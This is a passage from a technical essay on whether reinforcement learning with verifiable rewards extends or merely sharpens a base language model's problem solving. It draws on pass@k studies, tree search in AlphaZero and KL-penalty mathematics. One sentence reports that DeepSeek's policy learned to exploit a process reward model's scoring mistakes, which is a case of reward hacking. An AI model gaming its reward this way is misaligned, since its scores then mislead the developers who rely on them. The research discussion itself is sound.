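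A histogram of success rates on Minerva shows a similar pattern. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, as expected from sharpening, but more problems also had a rate of exactly zero.

Wu and colleagues turned this comparison into a method that sorts questions into four groups: those solved at least once by both models, by only the trained model, by only the starting model, or by neither. They used up to 8,192 samples per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other benchmarks, which covered science, logic, programming and factual questions. Several of them had worked on ProRL, an unusually long training run at Nvidia, so they had no obvious reason to understate what reinforcement learning can do.

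| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceeded gains in every row, as they did for an earlier version of ProRL and a model that works with images. In the five larger comparisons, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes.

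Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of solving it in any batch of that size, so two batches from the same model would often disagree. If this noise were the only cause, gains and losses would be about equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 23 would then occur about a third of the time, but one as uneven as 48 to 175 would almost never occur. The evidence for lost questions is therefore strong for ProRL and Skywork-OR1 and weak for Phi-4 and OLMo.

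The starting models also had little room to improve. Most were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The 7B version solved every AIME 2025 problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when the reference model already solves nearly every question, the trained model has few new ones to solve.

As training continues, a model can also fail on more of the problems it could originally solve. When Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with DAPO, its pass@256 on Olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. At step 30, the model solved 13 problems that the starting model had missed, but missed 22 that the starting model had solved. At step 300, those counts were 5 and 61. On AIME25 and Minerva, the model briefly did better than the starting model, then did worse.

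Whether a result counts as surpassing or sharpening depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. On a set of dice puzzles, ProRL solved every puzzle within 32 attempts, while its starting model solved 10%. The starting model also solved every puzzle when given 8,192 attempts, so what looks like surpassing at 32 attempts is sharpening at 8,192.

Wu and colleagues test whether a language model succeeds at least once in 8,192 attempts. AlphaStar's imitating policy, which would win an estimated one in 9,000 games against an opponent as strong as the final Terran policy, would have about a 60% chance of passing the same test. Nobody would judge a game-playing policy this way, so part of the contrast between the two fields comes from the stricter test applied to language models. The test doesn't explain all of it, because many of the trained language models lost their lead over their starting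 models within a few hundred attempts, and AlphaStar's imitating policy would still be far from catching up after that many games.

### Whether the base model would have written the same answers

Solving the same problems doesn't mean solving them in the same way. Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's answers were ones that the base model might have written, using a measure called perplexity. For an answer of T tokens, it is

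$$\text{PPL}=\left(P_1\times P_2\times\cdots\times P_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

where P₁ is the probability that the base model gives to the first token, P₂ its probability for the second, and so on, each time given the problem and the text so far. If it gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Lower values mean that the text is less surprising to the base model.

Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME24 problems from a 7B base model and from its trained version. The trained model's answers were about as likely under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

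Two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide a few unlikely but decisive ones. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 960 tokens in an answer and 0.1 to each of the other 40. The perplexity is about 1.21, compared with 1.11 if all 1,000 had a probability of 0.9, but the chance that the base model makes all 40 unlikely choices is one in 10⁴⁰. Other wordings might reach the same solution, so the base model may still be able to find it, but low perplexity doesn't show that it can.

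Zhang and colleagues found that a small number of tokens can make a large difference to accuracy. They generated answers by sampling from the base model, except where its most likely next token differed from the trained model's. At those positions they used the trained model's most likely token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

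Some of the gain came from the first word of the answer. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised pass@1 to 13.2%. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting that word by fixed rules made the base model worse. Forcing it after a formula block, wherever the base model was about to start a new section, cut pass@1 to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned where to stop and check, which is harder to copy than the habit of stopping.

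They also tested sharpening in its most literal sense with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales, so that likely answers become likelier. On MATH-500, this raised the 4B base model's pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. This is because power sampling favours the answers that the base model already finds most probable, whereas RLVR favours those that the verifier accepts. RLVR therefore does more than amplify the base model's existing probabilities, even when it stays within the set of problems that the base model can solve.

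The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems at 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model may be due to chance. The trained model seems to have learned useful choices that its own pass@256 does not fully reflect, perhaps because its answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not establish that reinforcement learning created new reasoning paths.

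### The objection about lucky guesses

In mathematics, the verifier usually checks only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would get at least one correct answer on about 64% of problems, and with 8,192 attempts, on almost all of them. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model with varied wrong answers is more likely to hit the right number by accident than a trained model that repeats the same few. Wu and colleagues found that training concentrated the final answers in every comparison. DAPO 32B's average answer entropy, a measure of how evenly its final answers are spread, fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

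Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this explains why base models catch up. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought (CoT), the written working before the answer, and the final answer are correct. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

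Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 32B with DAPO 32B, which other researchers had trained from it, on five mathematics benchmarks with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8B model distilled from a later version of R1 judged each piece of working three times. They reported results for three standards (at least one approval, a majority, and all three) and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts.

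The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized the answers. The gap was smaller on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and the trained model had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Some of the base model's correct answers were lucky. On an AIME 2024 question about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, it assumed that the rhombus was a square, made another error about where the diagonals cross, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

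Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer might improve the working. Let p be the share of sampled answers with correct working, α the chance that correct working leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that faulty working does. The average reward is μ = pα + (1−p)β, and with a large group of samples GRPO gives an answer with correct working an average advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

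where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, correct working gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and faulty working about −0.36. Training therefore favours correct working even though the verifier never reads it. But if faulty working led to the right answer more often on some problem, the same formula would reinforce the fault, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

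The theorem shows that training increases the frequency of correct reasoning that the model already samples. This is sharpening with a stricter standard of success, so the theorem doesn't show that RLVR goes beyond sharpening. The measured gap is better evidence that it does, since on AIME the trained model still led at 1,024 attempts, and the ordinary measure had hidden that lead.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the answers themselves. On GSM8K they looked at the hardest solved problems, those with success rates above zero but below 5%:

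| Benchmark | Base model: problems with at least one sound solution | Trained model: problems with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, after filtering | 5 of 6, plus one unclear | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Removing the AIME24 problems that the model sometimes got right without any working left 18 of the 30. The pass@k curves on those 18 followed the usual pattern. By this check, the base model knew how to solve most of the hard problems it got credit for.

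The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues asked whether a base model ever produced a sound solution, and checked a handful of problems by hand on a 7B model. Wen and colleagues measured how often this happened across whole benchmarks with a 32B model, but relied on an automatic judge. That judge may favour the trained model's style, because its instructions list missing steps as a fault and the base model writes much shorter answers. It might therefore fail solutions that are correct but terse. On AIME24, Wu and colleagues measured average lengths of 1,247 tokens for Qwen2.5 32B and 6,908 for DAPO 32B.

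Programming gives cleaner evidence than mathematics because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The programming curves looked much like the mathematics ones. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier version of ProRL gained 10 LiveCodeBench problems and lost 21 on one edition of the benchmark, while AceReason-Nemotron 7B gained 5 and lost 6. Wen and colleagues point out that AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported a lasting lead over the base model on a later edition, at up to 1,024 attempts. When Wu and colleagues tested the 7B model on that edition with 2,048 attempts, the base model solved 84 problems and the trained one solved 83.

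Lucky guesses probably make RLVR's loss of coverage in mathematics look larger than it is, especially on AIME with thousands of attempts. They don't explain why RLVR-trained models solve so few new programming problems. The best evidence in this dispute that RLVR can surpass a base model is the CoT-Pass@K gap on AIME 2025, which would be more convincing if human mathematicians had graded the reasoning in a large random sample of solutions.

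### Training that does add new problems

A limit on what a model can solve might come from its size or its training. Yue and colleagues compared several models built on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, including one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's output. The distilled model learned from R1's long written solutions, and its pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k. The 7B network was evidently large enough to learn more than pretraining had taught it.

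Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7B model on the same collection of problems, one on worked solutions and the other with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO copy did better with one attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the copy trained on solutions reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and the DAPO copy 55.2%. On Olympiad problems, training on solutions gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61.

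Training on worked solutions can directly raise the probability of steps that the model would almost never take by itself, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two. Its method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the base model's limit, supplies guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the new reasoning came from the teacher, this result doesn't show reinforcement learning discovering new methods on its own, as it did in AlphaGo Zero.

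### Larger models and commercial systems

All of these comparisons use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the 2026 replication by Zhang and colleagues stops at 8 billion. The base model behind R1 has several hundred billion. Size may well matter, since DeepSeek found that the same pure reinforcement learning method worked on its large model but did not work well on a 32B one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model starts with less correct reasoning to reinforce and more faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. If so, the published studies may underestimate what RLVR does at the largest scale. But a larger base model might also solve more problems within a few hundred attempts, leaving less for training to add, and nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

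Outsiders can't make this comparison for commercial systems. OpenAI sells access to reasoning models such as o1 but does not release the pretrained models underneath them. Anyone can sample o1 a thousand times per problem and estimate its pass@1000, but they can't tell how many of those problems its base model could already solve. A high score might come from better pretraining, imitation of worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, and pass@k for the finished product does not show which.

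An open model of similar size is a poor substitute for the missing base model, because its pretraining data would differ. The perplexity test also can't be run without the base model, because it needs that model's token probabilities. Only the developer can run either test, and only if it kept the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning began.

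## Tree search as a source of training targets

AlphaZero's network learned from moves chosen by a tree search, which were usually stronger than the moves the network would have chosen without it. In RLVR, a language model learns only from its own answers. This difference may be why game programs improved so far beyond their starting policies. Each improvement in the network also strengthened the search, which then gave the network better moves to learn from.

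### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo Zero introduced the loop, and AlphaZero kept nearly all of it. The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and legal moves as its branches. For every move a from a position s, the program stores a visit count N, a total value W, a mean value Q = W/N, and a prior P, the probability that the network's policy gives the move. The tree grows through simulations, each of which goes from the root to the edge of the tree and back. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

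A simulation begins with selection. From the root downwards, the program keeps taking the move with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The other term, weighted by the constant c, is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice of move depends more on Q and less on the prior.

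Selection ends at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The program runs the network once on this position, which gives a probability for each legal move and a value v between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. It then expands the tree by adding each legal move with its probability as P and with N, W and Q at zero. In the last step, backup, the program retraces its path, adds 1 to the visit count N of every move on it, adds v to each total W (with the sign reversed for the other player's moves) and recalculates each mean Q.

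After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, the temperature τ is 1, so the program picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, which keeps the games varied. After that, τ is close to zero and the program plays the most-visited move.

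When the game is over, every position in it becomes a training example with two targets, the search probabilities π and the winner z (+1 or −1). Training reduces the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)+c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where p is the network's own policy and the last term discourages very large parameters. The middle term is the formula with which the 2016 AlphaGo imitated human players, except that the search's probabilities replace the human's single move. AlphaGo Zero is thus also an imitator, but the player it imitates improves with it.

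A move with a tiny prior might never get a visit, and the network would then learn to give it an even smaller one. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

$$P(a)=0.75\,p(a)+0.25\,\eta(a)$$

The noise η comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of its weight on a few randomly chosen moves. The search will try those moves but can still reject them.

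### How an unlikely move wins the search

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.95 and B a prior of 0.05, but B is better. Every position the search reaches through A has a value of 0.1, and every position it reaches through B has a value of 0.5. Let c be 1. Both moves initially score zero, so let the first simulation go to A.

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next simulation |
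|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.050 | A |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.373 | 0.158 | A |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.268 | 0.274 | B |
| 31 | 30 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.639 | B |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.406 | 0.507 | B |

For the first 30 simulations, the search follows the prior and chooses A. Each visit lowers A's bonus and raises B's, and on the 31st simulation the search tries B. A single evaluation of 0.5 is enough for it to keep choosing B. After 100 simulations, A has 30 visits and B has 70, so the training target gives B a probability of 0.70, compared with the network's 0.05. With 1,600 simulations, B's share of visits would be about 94%.

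The example depends on B's prior not being too small. If it were 0.0001, the search would need about a million simulations before it first tried B. Root noise can raise the prior. If η puts a fifth of its weight on B, the prior rises to 0.05 and the search proceeds as in the table. That will seldom happen in any one search, but AlphaGo Zero's first training run comprised 4.9 million games, with a search before every move. The search can also reach B sooner if A's value is low. If that value were −0.05 instead of 0.1, the search would first try B after about 370 simulations even with a prior of 0.0001, because an untried move starts with a Q of zero.

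### Move 37

The best-known improbable move is AlphaGo's 37th in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. The move was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win. In a post just after the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

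The post attributes this figure to "our data" without explaining the calculation. AlphaGo's imitating policy produced such estimates, so the figure may well be that policy's probability for the move, which would make it the prior in the search. If so, the starting policy was capable of playing move 37. Sampling it 8,192 times from that position, the number of attempts that Wu and colleagues allowed their language models, would have given about a 56% chance of seeing the move at least once. The policy could not tell that this rare choice was better than its usual ones, but the search could, because it could follow each move forward and compare the resulting positions.

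AlphaGo chose Move 37 by lookahead during the game, so the move is evidence more about search during play than about search as a source of training targets. But the version that played Lee had also learned a little from search. Silver and colleagues explain that they trained its value network on the results of fast games AlphaGo played against itself, and repeated this several times.

Google gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game AlphaGo lost. The search spends few simulations on replies with a very low prior, so AlphaGo may have underestimated this move, although Google's post does not offer this explanation.

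### How far the search stays ahead

When AlphaGo Zero's training ended, after 40 days and 29 million games, the network was still far stronger with search than without it. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the network with search. So the network could still have learned a great deal from the search.

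DeepMind's next program, MuZero, also played better with search than with its policy alone. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports this gap throughout training on the video game Ms. Pacman. Longer searches add much more strength in Go than in Ms. Pacman, and the paper suggests that lookahead helps most where precise planning matters.

Even when a teacher plays better than its pupil, the pupil may have improved for other reasons. The cleanest test of whether the teacher caused the improvement comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain of stones. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed much the same method as AlphaGo Zero and named it expert iteration. A neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate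 the moves of a tree search (the expert), and the improved network then guides the next searches.

On a 9-by-9 board, Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with the policy gradient that AlphaGo had used. Both methods started from the same network, already trained to imitate a plain tree search, and neither used a value network. Over five runs of each, expert iteration produced stronger policies for the same number of network evaluations, and the runs differed little. The comparison is fair because the count includes the evaluations used in expert iteration's searches. But the experiment used only one small board and about 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero.

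In a longer run, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts playing with it. An apprentice that copies a fixed expert normally ends up no stronger than that expert, but here each expert was stronger than the last, so the apprentices kept improving. With search, the resulting program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. MoHex had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009.

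The form of the target also mattered. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move the search chose and another on the search's full distribution of visits. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the network trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. The search visits moves that are nearly equally good a similar number of times, so training on visit counts penalizes the network less for confusing them.

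*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested variants of MuZero to see where its search helped. The eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots and 9-by-9 Go, and scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and full MuZero got 100%.

| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead for the targets, none for choosing moves | 46.7% |
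| Full search for the targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing moves during training only | 66.7% |

Search therefore helped in two ways, by supplying better targets and by steering the program into more useful positions to learn from. Deep search was often unnecessary, and looking only two steps ahead did surprisingly well even in Go. A tree is not required either, since *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) runs expert iteration with a planner that doesn't build one. All these planners can improve on the current policy at a given position before training on it.

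### What a plain policy gradient does with the same position

A policy gradient has no such step and learns only from the moves it samples. In the two-move example, a policy that gives B a probability of 0.05 plays B in one game out of twenty. B's value of 0.5 corresponds to winning 75% of games, and A's value of 0.1 to winning 55%. Because B is rarely played and the result of any single game is noisy, it takes many games to detect that B is better.

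The size of the average update can be calculated as well. A network produces a raw score for each move and then converts the scores into probabilities. The policy's average value is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12, and the policy gradient's average push on B's raw score is

$$p_B\,(Q_B-\bar Q)=0.05\times(0.5-0.12)=0.019$$

When the network instead copies the visit counts from the 100-simulation search, the push is

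$$\pi_B-p_B=0.70-0.05=0.65$$

That is 34 times as large. The ratio overstates the search's advantage, because the search used 100 network evaluations on this one position and a developer can always choose a bigger step size. The important difference is that the policy gradient's push is multiplied by p_B. If B's probability is 0.0001, that push shrinks to 0.00004, because the policy hardly ever plays B. A search that has tried B and found it good produces a large push however small B's probability was.

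RLVR has the same limitation, since the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. Training a policy to copy a search does more than reweight samples, but the two methods are partly similar. Hamrick and colleagues cite a proof that MuZero's update approximates an algorithm that limits the KL divergence between each new policy and the last.

### Exact rules and a learnable value

Search can supply good targets only if the program can compute the position each move leads to and tell good positions from bad ones. AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go and used them during search to work out the position after any sequence of moves. It also used them to score any simulation that reached the end of a game, which could last at most 722 moves.

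Tree search does not require exact rules. MuZero learned an abstract model of its environment and searched within that, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. However, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) finds that the model's predictions become less accurate for policies unlike the ones that generated its training data. A search that ignores the policy's recommendations soon catches up with a guided one as simulations increase if it uses the true rules, but much more slowly if it uses MuZero's learned model. The recommendations seem to keep the search away from lines of play where the model is wrong, which also means that the search cannot stray far from what the policy already does.

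Language has an exact simulator in a trivial sense, because the state after a model writes a token is the old text plus that token, so nothing has to be learned. Evaluating states and searching through so many choices are harder. A 19-by-19 Go board offers at most 362 choices, counting the option to pass, so 1,600 simulations could try each one four times, but they could not try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary even once. A single stone can also decide a game, while most tokens only settle the wording.

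DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1, according to an appendix to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that each could serve as a move. A value model trained beforehand guided the search towards answers. The team then trained both the policy and the value model on the questions and the answers found, and repeated the cycle, much as AlphaZero does.

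DeepSeek's tree search did not scale, for two reasons. First, the space of possible token sequences is exponentially larger than the search space in chess, so the team capped the number of continuations at each point in the tree, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. Second, the value model guided every step, so its errors carried over into the answers, and training a model to judge unfinished reasoning is hard. AlphaGo's value network improved along with its play, but DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle.

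DeepSeek ran into a similar difficulty when it tried a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. The team could not easily define a step or determine whether an intermediate one was correct, and the policy learned to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. In Go, every finished game gives a reliable label for every position in it, and a position contains everything the network needs to predict the winner. A partial proof is harder to label because it may be one idea away from success or may already contain a fatal error, and the final result does not reliably show which.

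The appendix gives no scores for the failed search, and the team cautions that its failures do not show that the approach cannot work. Search guided by a pre-trained value model did improve answers at inference time, but the team could not use those answers to improve the model iteratively. Later systems set up the search differently. *DeepSearch* (2025) places tree search inside RLVR and treats a block of 256 tokens as one move. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, searches for proofs in a formal language.

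### Programs that learned without search

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not use tree search, yet AlphaStar far surpassed the policies it started from, which were trained to imitate humans. Reinforcement learning can therefore surpass a starting policy without search, even when that policy already has human skill.

Go seemed to be an exception until recently, because the strongest Go programs all relied on search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero without it. QZero has a single network, which estimates a value Q for each of the 362 possible moves. Its policy gives higher probability to moves with higher values. After each move in a self-play game, training pushes the estimate for that move towards

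$$y=r-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\big(Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big)$$

where r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and s′ is the position the opponent then faces. The sum is roughly how good that position is for the opponent, which is why the formula subtracts it. The α term rewards keeping several moves in play. Results at the end of the game thus work their way back to earlier positions, one move at a time. The program compares moves by a learned estimate and never plays out alternatives.

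QZero started from random play and trained for five months on seven consumer graphics cards. One card generated games and six trained the network. AlphaZero had used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 to train. QZero then played people online, again with no search, and settled at 5 dan, which Liu and Wang equate with 2,000 to 2,100 Elo.

| Program | Search in training | Search in play | Rating |
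|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's imitating policy | no | no | 1,517 |
| QZero | no | no | 2,000–2,100 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | yes | no | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | no | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | yes | 5,185 |

Liu and Wang describe QZero as comparable to AlphaGo, but they mean AlphaGo without its search, which they rate at about 2,200. That rating is hard to reconcile with the AlphaGo paper, where the policy trained by imitation was rated 1,517 and a day of self-play added about 240 points. By the paper's numbers, QZero is stronger than AlphaGo without search. It is about 1,000 points weaker than the AlphaGo that beat professionals. QZero's rating is also estimated from another platform's ranks, so small differences between the rows mean little.

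The more important comparison is between QZero and AlphaGo Zero's network playing alone, because neither then uses search in play. AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned from search, is about 1,000 points stronger. It was also roughly twice as deep and trained with far more computation, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of search alone. QZero was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it. They leave open whether learning or search makes better use of computation, and suggest that the two might be about equal.

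Search is probably best understood as an efficient way to improve a policy when the rules are exact and positions are easy to evaluate. The Hex experiment is the strongest evidence for this, and nobody has yet trained a Go program without search to the level of the best professionals. DeepSeek's failure suggests that search is not enough without a reliable value estimate. The lack of search cannot by itself explain why RLVR mostly sharpens, because AlphaStar surpassed its starting policy without search, even though its training penalized every departure from that policy.

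## How KL regularization ties a policy to its starting point

Many recipes for language models include a penalty like AlphaStar's, measured from the base model, and it offers a simple explanation for sharpening:

1. Training subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the base model.
2. The trained policy therefore stays close to the base model.
3. A policy close to the base model cannot solve problems that the base model could not.

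Some developers drop the KL penalty, including Yue and colleagues, who left it out of their training runs to avoid constraining what the model could learn. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that others have called the penalty needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Whether it explains sharpening depends on how strong it is, which policy it measures distance from, and what happens when models are trained without it.

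### What the penalty allows

For a single question, the objective with KL regularization is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the reference policy, usually the base model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. To find the policy that maximizes J, write the reward as β ln exp(r/β) and put both terms inside one average:

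$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right]=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the sum of π₀(y)exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. The policy π affects only the last term of J. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the best policy is π*.

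*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update in which the pretrained model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In this view, the base model's influence never disappears, because each answer's final probability is its starting probability times a factor that depends only on its reward.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the factor is exp(1/β) for every correct answer and 1 for every wrong one. If p is the base model's probability of success and p′ is the probability under π*, then

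$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If β is 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 22,000. A base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts then reaches a success rate of about 69%. One that succeeds once in a trillion attempts still almost never succeeds, at about once in 45 million attempts.

This happens because the penalty can exceed the reward for success. If a policy moves all its probability onto correct answers and keeps their original proportions, its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/p), where p is the starting policy's probability of answering correctly. The penalty is then β ln(1/p). For the first model that is 0.92, just under the maximum reward of 1. For the second it is 2.76, so a policy that solved the problem reliably would score worse than one that always failed. The penalty equals the maximum reward when p is about one in 22,000.

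The relative probabilities of correct answers stay the same. Suppose the first model reaches the right answer by a common method with probability 0.00009 and by a rare one with probability 0.00001. Under π* the probabilities are about 0.62 and 0.07, still nine to one. Wu and colleagues proved that this idealized sharpening cannot lower pass@k. A penalty that worked exactly as the formula describes would therefore limit how many new problems a model could solve, but it would not make the model fail problems it could already solve.

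The strength of the limit depends heavily on β. Yue and colleagues tested a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which gives a factor of exp(1,000) in the formula, a number with 435 digits. With that factor, the model that succeeded once in a trillion attempts would become almost perfectly reliable. The penalty is weaker still if the training code averages the divergence over the tokens of an answer instead of summing it. At such a setting, the penalty does not in practice limit which problems the optimal policy can solve.

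### A reference policy that moves

The limit also depends on the reference policy staying fixed. If the algorithm replaces the reference with the newly trained policy after each round, the factor applies again each time, and after n rounds the optimum is

$$\pi_n(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

With β still at 0.1, the success rates are:

| Rounds | Start: one in 10,000 | Start: one in a trillion |
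|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000000000001 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.00000002 |
| 2 | above 0.9999 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | above 0.9999 | 0.91 |

Three rounds of training, with the reference updated after each, have the same effect as one round against the original model with β cut to a third. Updating the reference therefore removes the ceiling in theory, but the relative probabilities of the correct answers still don't change.

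The calculation assumes that the reward of every possible answer is available, but in practice the algorithm gets rewards only for the answers it samples. At a success rate of one in a trillion, ten million samples have about a one in 100,000 chance of containing a success. Without a success, the policy gradient has nothing to reinforce, so the first round in the right-hand column would probably never happen. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 GRPO groups of eight answers would contain a correct one.

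Penalties with a moving reference are common in reinforcement learning outside language models. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several algorithms, including TRPO, MPO and one version of PPO, that penalize the divergence between the new policy and the previous one. The penalty is meant to make each update gradual, and it does not hold the policy near where it began. The paper also introduces KLENT, an agent for two-player games that learns with this kind of regularized update and without tree search.

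AlphaZero belongs in this group too, although its designers did not write its search as a penalty. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the search's visit counts approximate the policy $\bar\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\bar\pi),\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

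Here π_θ is the network's current policy, Q(a) is the search's estimate of the value of move a, N is the number of simulations, |A| is the number of legal moves and c is the exploration constant. The weight λ_N falls roughly as one over the square root of N, so a longer search relies more on its value estimates and less on the network's policy.

The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the language-model objective, which changes the solution to

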